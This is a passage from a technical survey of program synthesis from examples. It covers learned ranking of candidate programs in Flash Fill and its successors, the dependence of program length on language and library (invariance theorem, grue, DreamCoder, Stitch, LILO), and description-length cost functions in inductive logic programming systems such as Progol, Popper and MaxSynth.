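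The training data needed no hand-written programs. Each task came with five examples, and a program counted as right if it fit all five and wrong if it fit only some. The training objective adds up, over all examples,

sign(highest score of a wrong program − highest score of a right program).

This is 1 when a wrong program comes out on top and −1 when a right one does. If one right program scores 2.5, another scores 0.1 and the best wrong one scores 2.0, the example counts as a success, because any right program gives the user the right outputs. But the sign and the maximum change abruptly, which rules out gradient descent, a method that improves weights in small steps. Singh and Gulwani replaced them with smooth versions:

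tanh(c₁ · (M(wrong) − M(right))), where M(S) = (1/c₂) · log Σ exp(c₂ · score(p)) over the programs p in S.

M is close to the highest score in the set when c₂ is large. Gradient descent on the smooth objective can still get stuck in a poor solution, so it was run from 1,000 random starting points.

The test used 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums. In one random split, with 123 tasks held out for testing, the learned ranking solved 91 (74 percent) from a single example, and the hand-written preferences solved none. Over ten splits, the learned ranking needed an average of 1.49 examples per task, and the hand-written preferences needed 4.17. The learned ranking added about 20 milliseconds to each task.

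Zero is a surprisingly low score for the hand-written ranking. In a later study with similar tasks, choosing the shortest program, after excluding those that only print a constant, solved 37 percent of tasks from one example. The definition of a right program is also loose. If none of a task's five names had a middle part, R2 would count as right even for a user who wanted middle initials.

### Scoring what a program does

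A ranking function can also use the program's behavior. *Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* takes this approach to the "Dr. Rebecca" task, in which PROSE later produced "Do. Oliver". Ellis and Gulwani found that learning weights for the program's structure led to the same error. But the wrong program copies the "r" in "Dr." from the first letter of "Rebecca" and then copies the whole name, so it uses that letter twice. Programs that people want seldom copy the same part of the input twice, and a penalty for overlapping copies was enough to rank the wrong program lower.

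Ellis and Gulwani also scored the outputs for the whole column, including the rows the user hadn't filled in. In one task, the user turned "[CPT-00350" into "[CPT-00350]". PROSE returned a program that always adds a bracket, so a later cell that already had one became "[CPT-115]]". Ellis and Gulwani's system groups outputs by pattern, using about 30 building blocks such as digits, names and English words. It penalizes programs whose outputs fall into many groups or are blank. The extra bracket puts one cell in a group of its own, so the system chose a longer program that adds a bracket only where one is missing.

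The shortest-path method can't compute scores like these, because they depend on the complete program and on every row. So the system has PROSE list its 1,000 best programs, then rescores each one. A program's probability is proportional to exp(score), and the system adds up the probabilities of programs that give the same outputs. Training maximizes the average probability of the right outputs, which is the expected share of tasks solved if the system picks outputs at random with those probabilities. In use, the system picks the most probable outputs.

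The data were 447 string tasks and 488 tasks of extracting text from files. The percentages below are for the string tasks.

| Ranking based on | Training tasks | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Program structure | 77.9 | 57.9 |
| Outputs | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Structure, outputs and execution | 88.4 | 83.5 |
| PROSE's hand-tuned score | 76.4 | |

The structure-based ranking lost 20 points on new tasks, so it had overfit the training tasks, much as a program can overfit its examples. Ranking by outputs alone was more reliable. The combined ranking did better on unseen tasks than PROSE did on tasks its engineers had used to tune it. On text extraction the gain was smaller, 69.2 percent against 65.8.

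Ellis and Gulwani added examples to each task until a correct program appeared among the 1,000 candidates, so these figures are not quite success rates from one example. One example was enough for every extraction task and for 91 percent of the string tasks. Listing 1,000 string programs took 2.9 seconds on average, a long wait for someone filling in a spreadsheet, compared with 0.4 seconds for listing one.

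### Ranking during the search

Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time*, went back to scores that the synthesizer can use while it searches. The score of a program P with parts P₁, P₂ and so on is

s(P) = θ · features(P) + Σ wⱼ · s(Pⱼ), with every wⱼ ≥ 0.

The features describe the operation at the top of the program, such as whether it joins two constants, and θ holds the features' weights. Since no wⱼ is negative, a better-scoring part never worsens the sum, so the search can keep only a few of the best candidates for each part.

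Training such a ranker has two complications. The first is that examples show whether a complete program is right, but not whether its parts are. Natarajan and colleagues counted a part as right if it occurred in at least one right program. The second is that the ranker also determines which programs the search produces, so a new ranker soon has to score programs that weren't in its training data. To deal with this, Natarajan and colleagues first searched with a preference for short programs, trained a ranker on the results, then searched again with the new ranker, repeating the process for six rounds.

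They tried several objectives. One compares pairs of right and wrong programs or program parts and penalizes each pair ranked in the wrong order. Another scores each right program by the worst comparison in its construction, since one bad choice can remove the program from the search. For each task, it counts only the right program with the best score.

The experiment used 740 real string, number and date tasks, 100 for training and 640 for testing. The table shows the percentage of test tasks solved.

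| Ranking | One example | One example, right program in top ten | Two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 22 | 38 | 60 |
| Shortest program | 37 | 49 | 69 |
| Short, with few constants | 44 | 60 | 72 |
| Learned from pairs | 67 | 75 | 83 |
| Learned from the worst comparison | 65 | 79 | 81 |
| PROSE's hand-tuned score | 72 | | 85 |

PROSE's score took experts two years to develop, and its engineers tuned it on all 740 tasks, so its 72 percent doesn't measure performance on unseen data. The learned ranker came close with 100 tasks. A second example raised the random ranking from 22 percent to 60 percent, almost as large a gain as good weights gave.

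A learned ranker is also easier to adapt to a particular group of users. After training on the original tasks, the ranker ranked rounding toward zero above rounding to the nearest multiple, probably because both gave the right answer in many of those tasks. When a user rounded 112 to 110, it chose a program that also turned 117 into 110, although the user wanted 120. Natarajan and colleagues repeated three rounding tasks ten times in the training data and retrained the ranker. The weight for rounding to the nearest multiple rose from 0.03 to 1.97, while the weight for rounding toward zero rose from 0.19 to 0.93, and the ranker chose the right program from one example. Repeating two date tasks similarly affected whether the chosen program wrote the third of the month as "3" or "03".

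### FlashFill++ and Excel in 2026

*FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2022) replaces part of the score with a fixed order. Its language has more than 40 operations, including ones for dates and numbers, and many overlap. The grammar orders the alternatives, and the synthesizer tries a later one only if the earlier ones produce no program consistent with the examples. Programs with conditionals, for instance, come after all programs without them. When two programs differ in several places, the order gives the most weight to the choice nearest the top of the program. An ordinary score then ranks only the programs that the order leaves tied.

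One task is to turn "The price is $24.58 and 46 units are available." into "24.00". A short program copies "24" and adds ".00", while a longer one reads the number 24.58, rounds it down and formats the result. If a system ranks programs by adding up weights for their operations, someone has to tune those weights so that the longer program ranks first. FlashFill++ prefers the longer program because it tries number operations before joining strings. The same kind of ordering helps with months. Given "nov" and "November", earlier tools could learn to add "ember", which is right for only two months of the year and turns "jan" into "Janember". A synthesizer that tries date operations first reads "nov" as a month.

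The order never removes the last consistent program, so FlashFill++ can still solve every task that its language could solve without the order. But a fixed order can be wrong for a particular user. If a column of part numbers such as "3-14" happens to fit a date program, a synthesizer that tries date programs first won't try string programs until another example rules the date program out.

Excel now has a successor to Flash Fill, Formula by Example, which writes formulas. ICAEW's *Formula by Example* explains that Flash Fill inserts fixed values, whereas formulas update when the source data change. According to Solodkin (2023), in *More on Formula by Example*, a Microsoft post updated in October 2025, the tool searches symbolically for formulas that match the examples and then ranks them. The post demonstrates it on tasks including extracting initials. The tool was available in Excel for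 the web, and in Excel for Windows with a subscription to Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. A reader commented under the post that the tool's formulas for names would fail on names less tidy than those demonstrated.

Microsoft has also added formula suggestions in Excel that don't start from examples. *Faster formula writing with formula completion in Excel for Windows* (Solodkin, 2025) introduced a Copilot feature that proposes formulas as the user writes them. *Formula completion with Copilot in Excel* (Microsoft, 2025) describes suggestions that appear when the user types "=" and are based on the context of the sheet. The web version was still rolling out in February 2026.

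### When the top program is wrong

A learned ranking reflects the tasks in its training data, so a ranker that does well on average can still fail on a particular task. In the rounding case, little in the training tasks favored the kind of rounding the user wanted. Weights learned from Excel help forums may suit office data but work less well on laboratory records or on names from another country.

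Sometimes a correct program narrowly misses first place. With the worst-comparison objective, Natarajan and colleagues found a correct program in the top ten for 79 percent of tasks but in first place for only 65 percent. In a model like Ellis and Gulwani's, if there are only two sets of outputs and their scores differ by 0.1, their probabilities are about 52 and 48 percent. The user sees only the top-ranked result unless the synthesizer shows the alternatives or asks for another example.

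Even a program that scores far above the others can be wrong. *Neural-Guided Deductive Search for Real-Time Program Synthesis from Examples* (2018) compares two programs that fit the same example. Given "Yoshua Bengio", one returns "Y Bengio" and the other "s Bengio". A test for memorizing would not catch the second program, because it is a general rule, though a wrong one. A good ranker should score it far below the first, but the same ranker can give an equally large lead to a rule that suits most people and not the current user.

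Better training can't remove this last kind of error. Two users with identical columns can type the same examples and still want different initials for Ludwig van Beethoven, and a ranking function that takes only the column and the examples as input returns the same program to both.

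## Choosing the language and library in which length is measured

A learned ranking depends on the tasks used to learn its weights. Program length similarly depends on the language, though it looks more objective. For example, R1 is 60 bits long because it has 15 operations at 4 bits each, and another grammar could make T the shorter program.

### The invariance theorem

There is a mathematical limit on how much the language can matter. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Call it K_A(x) for programs in language A and K_B(x) for programs in language B. If both languages are universal, meaning that they can express any computation, the invariance theorem gives a constant c such that

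|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c for every string x.

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, proves by simulation that K_A(x) and K_B(x), the lengths of the shortest programs for x in languages A and B, differ by at most a constant c. Putting an interpreter for B, written in A, in front of the shortest B program for x gives an A program that outputs x. The interpreter has the same length whatever x is, so K_A(x) exceeds K_B(x) by at most that length. Swapping the languages gives the other direction, and c is the length of the longer interpreter. The proof also requires that each language accept the other's programs at their original length. Bédard mentions a universal machine that fails this condition because it reads the other program as a row of 1s, which makes the program exponentially longer.

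For long strings, a fixed constant hardly matters. *The Relativity of Induction* (2020) describes the usual conclusion that enough data will outweigh any difference between the priors that two languages produce. But programming by example deals with short programs and few examples. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected reasonable languages to agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Even a difference of hundreds of bits could exceed the entire length of R1, which is 60 bits.

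Suppose c is 500 bits. In another language, R1 could then take up to 560 bits, and T could be up to 500 bits shorter than before. The theorem therefore guarantees that R1 stays shorter only if T takes more than 1,060 bits in the original language. If T is a bare list of outputs at 16 bits each, it passes that length at the 67th name. The true constant could be much larger than 500 bits, and *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy* (2016) points out that it can be arbitrarily large in practice.

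### One built-in routine can reverse the ranking

Adding one operation to the language can make either program very short. If operations must take a whole number of bits, each one takes 5 bits instead of 4 once there are more than 16. The table gives lengths in bits after the examples for Ada Lovelace and Alan Turing, with T storing the full names as keys.

| Language | R1 | T |
|---|---|---|
| 16 basic operations | 60 | 216 |
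| Basic operations and `initials` | 5 | 216 |
| Basic operations and `answers` | 75 | 5 |

The `initials` routine does what R1 does, so R1 becomes a single 5-bit call, which is shorter than the 16 bits for storing "AL". The `answers` routine contains T's two rows, so T becomes a single call and R1 gets longer.

Building in `initials` helps only users who want R1. If the designer had built in R2 instead, R2 would be the shortest program for the same two examples. If a program of L bits has prior weight 2^(−L), shortening a rule from 60 bits to 5 multiplies its weight by 2^55, or about 36 quadrillion.

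*Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes the general form of the trick behind `answers`. Someone can modify an existing language by changing only what one very short program does, making it run a long program of their choice. The new language is still universal, and the invariance theorem still holds for it, with a constant at least as large as the difference in length between the two programs.

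### Grue

The philosopher Nelson Goodman made a similar argument about ordinary words in 1955. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) retells it. Something is "grue" if it is green before January 1, 2030 and blue afterwards, and "bleen" if it is blue before that date and green afterwards. Every emerald seen so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" seems simpler than "all emeralds are green until 2030 and then blue". But for people whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen", "all emeralds are grue" is the shorter hypothesis, because they would have to describe green emeralds as grue until 2030 and then bleen.

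The same thing can happen with initials. Let G be a program that does the same as R1, except that it prints "ZZ" for Grace Brewster Hopper. If a language has G as a basic operation and lacks R1, then G is the short program, and R1 has to be written as "G, except print GBH for Grace Brewster Hopper".

Goodman's own answer was that "green" has a record of successful predictions and "grue" doesn't. He called this entrenchment. Richard Swinburne answered that people can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date, but can't tell whether it is grue. The equivalent test for a program is whether it has to recognize a particular input. In any programming language, G has to recognize Hopper's name and R1 doesn't. But a correct table of dialing codes also has to recognize particular inputs, so this test would count against some programs that users want.

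Aaronson argues that "grue" goes "against the grain of the world", and compares it to a programming language that lacks multiplication but has the operation F(x, y) = 17x − y − x² + 2xy. A programmer could define multiplication once, for instance as (F(x, y) + F(x, x) − 33x + y)/2, and then forget about F. The definition adds a fixed number of bits, no matter how often the programmer multiplies. Aaronson therefore calls grue a "small-n effect", which matters less as learning problems get larger. In a less expressive language, however, some hypotheses can be exponentially longer.

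This reply works well for large problems, but with two names in a spreadsheet, n is very small. Aaronson accepts that vocabulary could matter when predicting the color of emeralds. In *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) list the choice of a reference machine among the theory's outstanding problems. They show that choosing a machine amounts to choosing an encoding scheme, and think it is easier to argue that an encoding is natural than that a machine is.

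### Charging for the library

Program synthesis has something close to entrenchment. A library is a set of named, reusable routines that a program can call at a small cost in length, and library learning adds routines that have proved useful in other programs. It looks for the library that minimizes

length of the library + total length of the programs written with it.

Suppose a piece of code takes 40 bits, and calling it from the library takes 6. With one call, the library version takes 40 + 6 = 46 bits, compared with 40 for writing the code in place. With two calls, it takes 52 bits, compared with 80. In general, a routine of s bits with calls of k bits saves space if programs call it more than s/(s − k) times. A routine of 8 bits with 6-bit calls needs at least five calls to save space.

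Counting the library's length in the total removes the advantage of `answers`. Storing T's table there takes 216 bits plus 5 for the call, which is more than writing the table in the program. The routine saves space only if a second task needs the same table, which is unlikely for two people's initials but quite likely for dialing codes. With the `initials` routine, the total is 65 bits for one task and 70 for two, compared with 60 and 120 without it.

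### DreamCoder, Stitch and LILO

Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that learns its library from the tasks it solves. It repeats three phases:

1. It searches for programs that solve the training tasks, starting with those that a neural network considers most probable, and keeps up to five per task.
2. It rewrites these programs to find parts they have in common, and adds a part to the library if that reduces the total length.
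3. It trains the network on the tasks it has solved and on random programs built from the library.

Rewriting programs can reveal patterns that are not visible in the original code. DreamCoder started with one program that doubled every number in a list and another that subtracted one from every number, both written with basic recursion. From these it extracted "map", the general routine for applying a function to every element. DreamCoder stored the roughly 10^14 possible rewrites of the two programs in a version space with about a million nodes.

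DreamCoder builds later library routines from earlier ones. It learned to filter a list, then to find the largest number, then the nth largest, and finally to sort. The sorting program makes five library calls. Without the library it would need 32 function calls, and Ellis and colleagues estimate that brute-force search would take more than 10^72 years to find that longer version. A larger library gives the search more options at each step, but the programs need far fewer steps.

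Ellis and colleagues trained DreamCoder on 128 generated text-editing tasks and tested it on 108 problems from the 2017 SyGuS competition. Before learning, it solved 3.7 percent of the problems within ten minutes, and afterwards it solved 79.6 percent. With the competition's limit of one hour and eight processors per problem, it solved 84.3 percent, while CVC4, the best entrant, had solved 82.4 percent. The competition provided a hand-made set of operations for each problem, whereas DreamCoder used one learned library for all of them. The problems consist of examples, so the percentages don't measure how often the programs would be right on other inputs.

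The slowest part of building the library is considering so many rewritten versions. Bowers, Olausson and colleagues (2022), in *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning*, avoid this with Stitch, which builds a routine piece by piece and checks where it matches the existing programs. Take these three expressions:

- 3 + (2 + 4) × 2
- 3 + 4 × (3 + x)
- 2 × (3 + x × (2 + 1))

The unfinished routine "3 + ?" matches four places, two of them in the second expression. Filling the gap with a product gives 3 + a × b, which matches three places and is the best choice here. Filling a gap never adds matches, so the total size of the matching code is an upper limit on what any finished version can save. Stitch discards an unfinished routine when this limit is below the saving from the best routine found so far.

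Stitch was 1,000 to 10,000 times faster than DreamCoder's method, used about a hundredth of the memory, and produced libraries that compressed the programs about as well. But Stitch compares the code as written, so it can miss patterns that appear only after rewriting. Bowers and colleagues found that the two methods complement each other.

*LILO* (Grand, Wong and colleagues, 2023) adds a language model that proposes programs from a written description of each task. An ordinary search looks for other programs, and Stitch builds a library from the solutions. Because Stitch gives routines labels such as "fn_42", a language model then gives each one a readable name and description. The table shows the average percentage of test tasks solved over three runs. The version of DreamCoder in the first row also uses the task descriptions.

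| | String editing | Scene reasoning | Drawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamCoder | 43.9 | 94.5 | 28.5 |
| Language model alone | 76.1 | 88.7 | 32.1 |
| Language model and search | 76.6 | 96.4 | 37.8 |
| LILO | 77.1 | 96.8 | 49.0 |
| Search alone, original language | 22.0 | 29.1 | 0.9 |
| Search alone, DreamCoder's library | 41.6 | 91.6 | 30.6 |
| Search alone, LILO's library | 64.3 | 92.6 | 41.1 |

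LILO's library added less than one point over a language model with search on two of the three kinds of task. It added 11 points on drawing, but those results varied widely between runs. The last three rows are a better test of the libraries themselves, because the search was the same each time, and they show large gains over the original language.

The names also mattered. Without the ordinary search, giving the model Stitch's unnamed routines reduced its score on string editing from 76 to 53 percent. Adding names and descriptions raised it only to 63 percent.

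### Libraries that nobody reuses

More recent systems often have a language model write the library. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, studied two such systems for mathematics, LEGO-Prover and TroVE, and found that they very rarely reused the routines in their libraries. The experiments suggested that the systems' gains came mainly from correcting mistakes and comparing several answers.

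*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) examines LEGO-Prover, which stores lemmas for use in later proofs. In 189 successful proofs with GPT-4o-mini, no stored lemma appeared word for word in more than one. With GPT-4o and an equal number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 29.3 percent of a sample of problems, while a simpler method with no library solved 23.1 percent. But each LEGO-Prover attempt used about six times as much computation. With equal computation, LEGO-Prover solved 23.8 percent, so almost all of its advantage disappeared.

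*Refactoring Codebases through Library Design* (Kovačič, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does include the library in the length it measures. Its system, Librarian, has a language model rewrite groups of Python programs to share routines. Librarian rejects rewrites that pass fewer tests than the originals, then keeps the one with the lowest total description length, which it calculates from a second language model's probabilities. On collections of 30 competition solutions, description length fell to 53 percent of the original, and the share of tests passed rose by 6.3 points to 90.7 percent. On average, about five programs used each routine, but 38 percent of the routines were used only once. Librarian scores each rewrite as a whole, so it can accept a single-use routine if the rest of the rewrite saves enough length.

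Kovačič and colleagues also tested whether such libraries help with new tasks. Adding their selection method to an earlier system, REGAL, raised the share of drawing tasks it solved from 49.3 to 69.9 percent, and the share of date tasks from 90.2 to 94.7 percent.

In *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation*, Baek, Lee and colleagues (2026) have a neural network learn its own basic operations. They don't want it to learn "left, then down" as one operation, because that wouldn't help with "down, then paint". Their system, NEO, chooses the number of steps k that minimizes λ^k times the error, where λ is greater than 1, so each extra step must reduce the error by more than a factor of λ. This penalizes long programs but not the operations themselves, whose number NEO limits in advance.

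Learning a library from a system's own solutions is also circular. The library affects which programs the search finds, and those programs determine the next library. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) notes that no theorem guarantees DreamCoder's loop will converge or avoid collapse. It proposes requiring a minimum saving from each new routine and keeping an archive of several libraries instead of one. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (2026) studies how people and models choose routines when they don't know what tasks will come next.

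### Making a fair comparison

A comparison of R1 with T by length should use a code and a library chosen before the examples are seen, as the Occam bound requires. If a routine is added to the library later, its full length should count toward the length of the program that uses it.

The length of a library learned from other tasks need not be added to the program's length, because the library is already part of the code in which length is measured. Such a library can greatly reduce the number of examples needed. If R1 is a 5-bit call to a routine learned from earlier tasks, the Occam bound guarantees an error of at most 5 percent after 130 random examples instead of 892. The earlier tasks must not include the examples in the new comparison, and the library will help only if those tasks have something in common with the new task.

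Repeating the comparison with a second reasonable code shows whether the result depends on the choice of code. With four names and the original code, R1 is slightly shorter than the bare list of outputs, at 60 bits against 64. Under a second code that uses 5 bits per operation and 9.4 bits for each pair of capital letters, R1 takes 75 bits and the list takes 38, so the list is shorter. With ten names, R1 is shorter under both codes, at 60 bits against 160 under the first and 75 against 94 under the second. For the primes, the result still depends on the code, because Ganeshan's program has to store them but a richer language can compute them. In such cases, length alone is not a good reason to choose either program.

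## Learning logical rules by compression

Researchers in inductive logic programming (ILP) have used length to choose between programs since the 1980s, and many of their systems also accept examples that contain mistakes. An ILP system starts with background knowledge, a set of known facts and rules, and the user adds positive and negative examples. The system looks for a hypothesis, a program made of logical rules that covers the positive examples and none of the negative ones. A hypothesis covers an example if the hypothesis and the background knowledge together imply the example.

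A standard test is Ryszard Michalski's trains problem, with five eastbound trains and five westbound ones. The background knowledge describes each train's cars, including their length, wheels, roof and load. Wahlig (2022), in *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures*, gives this solution:

`eastbound(A) :- has_car(A,B), short(B), two_wheels(B), roof_closed(B).`

The sign `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". A train A is eastbound if it has a car B that is short and has two wheels and a closed roof. Each piece, such as `short(B)`, is an atom. This rule has five atoms: the head before the sign and the four conditions after it.

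A system could instead return five facts, from `eastbound(train1)` to `eastbound(train5)`. ILP systems usually treat anything they can't derive as false, so this list classifies all ten trains correctly. But it is a memorizing program, like the lists of train names that Helff and colleagues got from some language models, and it would classify every new train as westbound.

### Progol's score

Muggleton (1995), in *Inverse Entailment and Progol*, described a system that learns one rule at a time. Progol takes the first positive example and builds the most specific rule that covers it. It then searches more general versions of that rule, giving each one the score

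f = p − (c + h) − n.

- p is the number of positive examples the rule covers.
- c is the number of conditions in the rule.
- h is the smallest number of conditions the rule still needs to connect its outputs to its inputs. It is always zero for `eastbound`, which has no output.
- n is the number of negative examples the rule covers.

Progol accepts the best rule if f is above zero and n is zero. It then removes the positive examples that the rule covers and starts again with the next remaining example. If no rule qualifies, Progol prints "no compression" and stores the example itself as a fact.

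Suppose there are ten eastbound and ten westbound trains, and Wahlig's rule is right about all of them.

| Program | p | c | h | n | f | Atoms saved, minus errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten facts, one per train | 1 each | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 each | 0 |
| Wahlig's rule | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
| "Every train is eastbound" | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | −1 |

Progol's score is only suitable for comparing single rules, because c leaves out the head. This adds one point to any rule's score, so a list of ten facts gains ten points, and its total of 10 exceeds the rule's 6. The last column corrects for this by counting every atom. It follows the measure behind the score, the length of the examples minus the length of the hypothesis, which Muggleton calls Occam compression. The ten facts are as long as the examples, so their compression is 0, while the rule replaces ten atoms with five.

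A rule with four conditions needs at least five positive examples to score above zero. Michalski's original problem has five, and Progol found a single rule for a train task of that size in a tenth of a second. With only four eastbound trains, Wahlig's rule would score zero, and Progol would store all four trains as facts unless a shorter rule fit.

### Popper and the smallest program

Since Progol adds one rule at a time, its complete program may be longer than necessary. *Learning programs by learning from failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2020) introduces Popper, which finds the program with the fewest atoms that covers every positive example and no negative ones. Popper tries programs in order of size and uses each failure to rule out others. If a program covers a negative example, it is too general, so Popper skips programs that only add rules to it. If it misses a positive example, it is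 too specific, so Popper skips programs that only add conditions to its rules.

In one small illustration, the program has to find the last letter of a name. The positive examples are "a" for "laura" and "e" for "penelope", and the negative ones are "m" for "emma" and "e" for "james". There are eight candidate programs, but Popper only has to test three:

1. "Take the first letter" covers neither positive example. Popper discards it, along with two programs that add conditions to it.
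2. "Take the second letter" covers both positive examples but also gives "m" for "emma". Popper discards it and two programs that combine it with another rule.
3. "Reverse the name and take the first letter" is right on all four examples, so Popper returns it.

The second candidate is a wrong general rule that fits both positive examples by coincidence, and only a negative example exposes it.

Popper can use variables but not names in its rules, so it can't write `eastbound(train1)`. It could still memorize the trains by describing each one's cars in detail in a separate rule. Cropper and Morel note that an ILP system can trivially build such a rule for every example. Popper returns a program like this only if no smaller one fits the examples.

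The smallest consistent program doesn't always compress the examples best. With three eastbound trains, Popper can return Wahlig's five-atom rule, which Progol would reject because listing the three trains as facts is shorter. If someone mislabels a westbound train as eastbound, Popper has to find a program that covers it, however long, and returns nothing if its language has no such program. A system that minimizes total description length can keep the short rule and encode that train as an exception.

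### MaxSynth and noisy examples

Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data*, extended Popper in this way. Their system, MaxSynth, minimizes a simple version of two-part description length:

cost = number of atoms + positive examples missed + negative examples covered.

For the twenty trains, the costs are:

| Program | Atoms | Errors | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
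| No rules | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten facts | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wahlig's rule | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| "Every train is eastbound" | 1 | 10 | 11 |

A fact adds one atom and removes one error, so memorizing is never better than having no rules at all. In Popper's language it is worse, because a rule for a single train needs a head and at least one condition. A single rule beats the empty program only if it covers more positive examples than its atoms and covered negative examples combined. If one of the westbound trains has the wrong label, the atoms and errors for Wahlig's rule total 6. Adding a second rule for that train would raise the total to at least 7, so MaxSynth leaves the train as an error.

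MaxSynth collects small programs that each cover some positive examples, even if they also cover negative ones. A constraint solver then finds the combination with the lowest total of atoms and misclassified examples. MaxSynth skips programs that can't be part of the best solution. For example, if a rule covers three positive examples, a more specific version covers at most those three, so a version with four or more atoms would add more to the total than it could remove. On one task, this reduced the number of programs MaxSynth tested from 21,025 to 136. Given enough time, MaxSynth always finds a program with the lowest possible total.

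Hocquette and colleagues added noise by randomly changing the labels of some training examples, then measured accuracy on unseen examples. They compared MaxSynth with Aleph, a system based on Progol, and with a version of Popper that is allowed to miss positive examples but not to cover negative ones. Each cell gives the percentage of correct predictions with 0, 10 and 20 percent noise.

| Task | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph |
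|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing a secret rule (zendo2) | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 64, 58 | 100, 65, 60 |
| Recursive list program (dropk) | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 54, 54 | 55, 50, 50 |
| Rock, paper, scissors (iggp-rps) | 100, 100, 100 | 100, 63, 59 | 100, 73, 50 |
| Another game (iggp-md) | 75, 65, 58 | 100, 76, 68 | 100, 85, 73 |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of the 42 tasks, counting each noise level separately, and significantly less accurate on four. On rock, paper, scissors with 30 percent noise, MaxSynth scored over 90 percent, while Popper and Aleph fell below 55 percent. The comparison with Aleph is less conclusive because Aleph ran with its default score, which ignores program size. Hocquette and colleagues say that tuning could improve Aleph's results.

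### Exceptions that are not noise

MaxSynth did worst on iggp-md, even without any noise. Popper found a program with 11 atoms that was right on every training and test example. MaxSynth returned a program with five atoms that missed two positive training examples, treating them as noise although they were correct. Its atoms and errors added up to 5 + 2 = 7, less than the 11 for Popper's program, but its accuracy on new examples was only 75 percent.

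The choice between these two programs depends on how many atoms an error counts as. If each error counts as w atoms, the shorter program's total is 5 + 2w, and the longer program has the lower total when w is above 3. More data would also favor the longer program. With four times as many examples and the same share of exceptions, the shorter program would make eight errors, for a total of 13 with each error counted as one atom.

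MaxSynth sets w to 1, which is convenient but has no special justification. In Quinlan and Rivest's code, identifying one exception among 1,000 examples takes about 20 bits, while choosing one of 32 possible conditions takes 5. In 1992, *Compression, Significance, and Accuracy* proposed a more principled measure, which compares the input and output tapes of a Turing machine that generates the examples from the hypothesis and a set of proofs. The measure handles noisy examples with codes that correct their labels.

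Recent systems often let the user set the weights. *HyDI* (2026) adds separate weights for missed positives and covered negatives to the objective. *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP* (2026) uses FastLAS2, which lets users assign penalties to individual examples and to the predicates in a rule. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) shows that penalties can change which answer is best. In its example, the rule "a if b" has length 2 and fits all the examples. This rule is the best answer if the examples have infinite penalties. If the penalty for missing the one positive example is only 1, the best answer is to have no rules.

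### Too few examples to compress

*An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* (Hocquette and Cropper, 2026) tests seven cost functions on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains. Hocquette and Cropper extended Popper to find a program that minimizes each one, so differences in search quality don't affect the comparison. The four functions that prioritize one kind of error generally did worse. The table shows the other three, with ties counted as first places.

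| What the system minimizes | Average accuracy | Domains in first place |
|---|---|---|
| Errors only | 88% | 7 |
| Errors first, then size | 87% | 15 |
| Errors plus size (MaxSynth's cost) | 83% | 10 |

MaxSynth's cost did significantly worse than the others on tasks with fewer than ten positive examples, and best on tasks with more than 100. These were different tasks, so differences other than the number of examples may have contributed. But the cost formula explains the failures on small tasks. On the satellite task, which has nine positive examples, MaxSynth's cost led to no rules. In another task, the best rule had five atoms and covered five positive and two negative examples. Adding it would have increased the cost by 7, for its five atoms and two negative examples, and reduced it by only 5, for the positive examples.

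The same problem affects spreadsheet tasks. One of the 25 domains has 328 string tasks, based on examples from users on online forums. Each task has five positive examples and no negative ones, so any program with five or more atoms scores no better than having no program. A user who supplies a few correct examples is better served by the criterion in the second row of the table, which selects the smallest consistent program when one exists. *Honey, I shrunk the hypothesis space (through logical preprocessing)* (2025) also minimizes errors first and then size.

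Using size to break ties made little difference on average. Compared with minimizing errors alone, it lowered accuracy by 4 percent on a set of drug-design tasks and raised it by 1 percent on Zendo, the game of guessing secret rules. The effect was statistically significant on artificial tasks but not on real data. Hocquette and Cropper suggest this is because artificial tasks tend to have simple underlying rules. Size could still matter in other languages. Every task limited the form of the rules, and Popper can't list examples by name. In a language that allows such lists, a system that minimized only errors could return one.

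### Learning without negative examples

If all the examples are positive, "every train is eastbound" makes no errors and has only one atom, so MaxSynth's cost favors it. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, avoid this by calculating the full length of a message that describes the rule and the examples. In their illustration, the possible examples are the numbers 0 to 9. The user gives 2 and 5 as positive examples and 3 as a negative one, and the candidate rule accepts prime numbers. The message has five parts:

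- 2 bits to name the condition "prime"
- 6.5 bits to state how reliable the rule's yes and no answers are
- 3.6 bits to state how many of the examples are prime
- 2 bits to say which three of the four primes are the examples
- 3.4 bits to give their labels, one of which the rule gets wrong

The total is 17.5 bits. Listing the three numbers and their labels directly would take about 10 bits, so three examples are too few for this rule to compress the data.

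The fourth part penalizes rules that are too general. Identifying the three examples takes 6.9 bits under a rule that accepts all ten numbers, 2 bits under the rule about primes, and none under a program that accepts only the examples. This part therefore favors memorizing, and the extra length of a program that memorizes has to outweigh that advantage.

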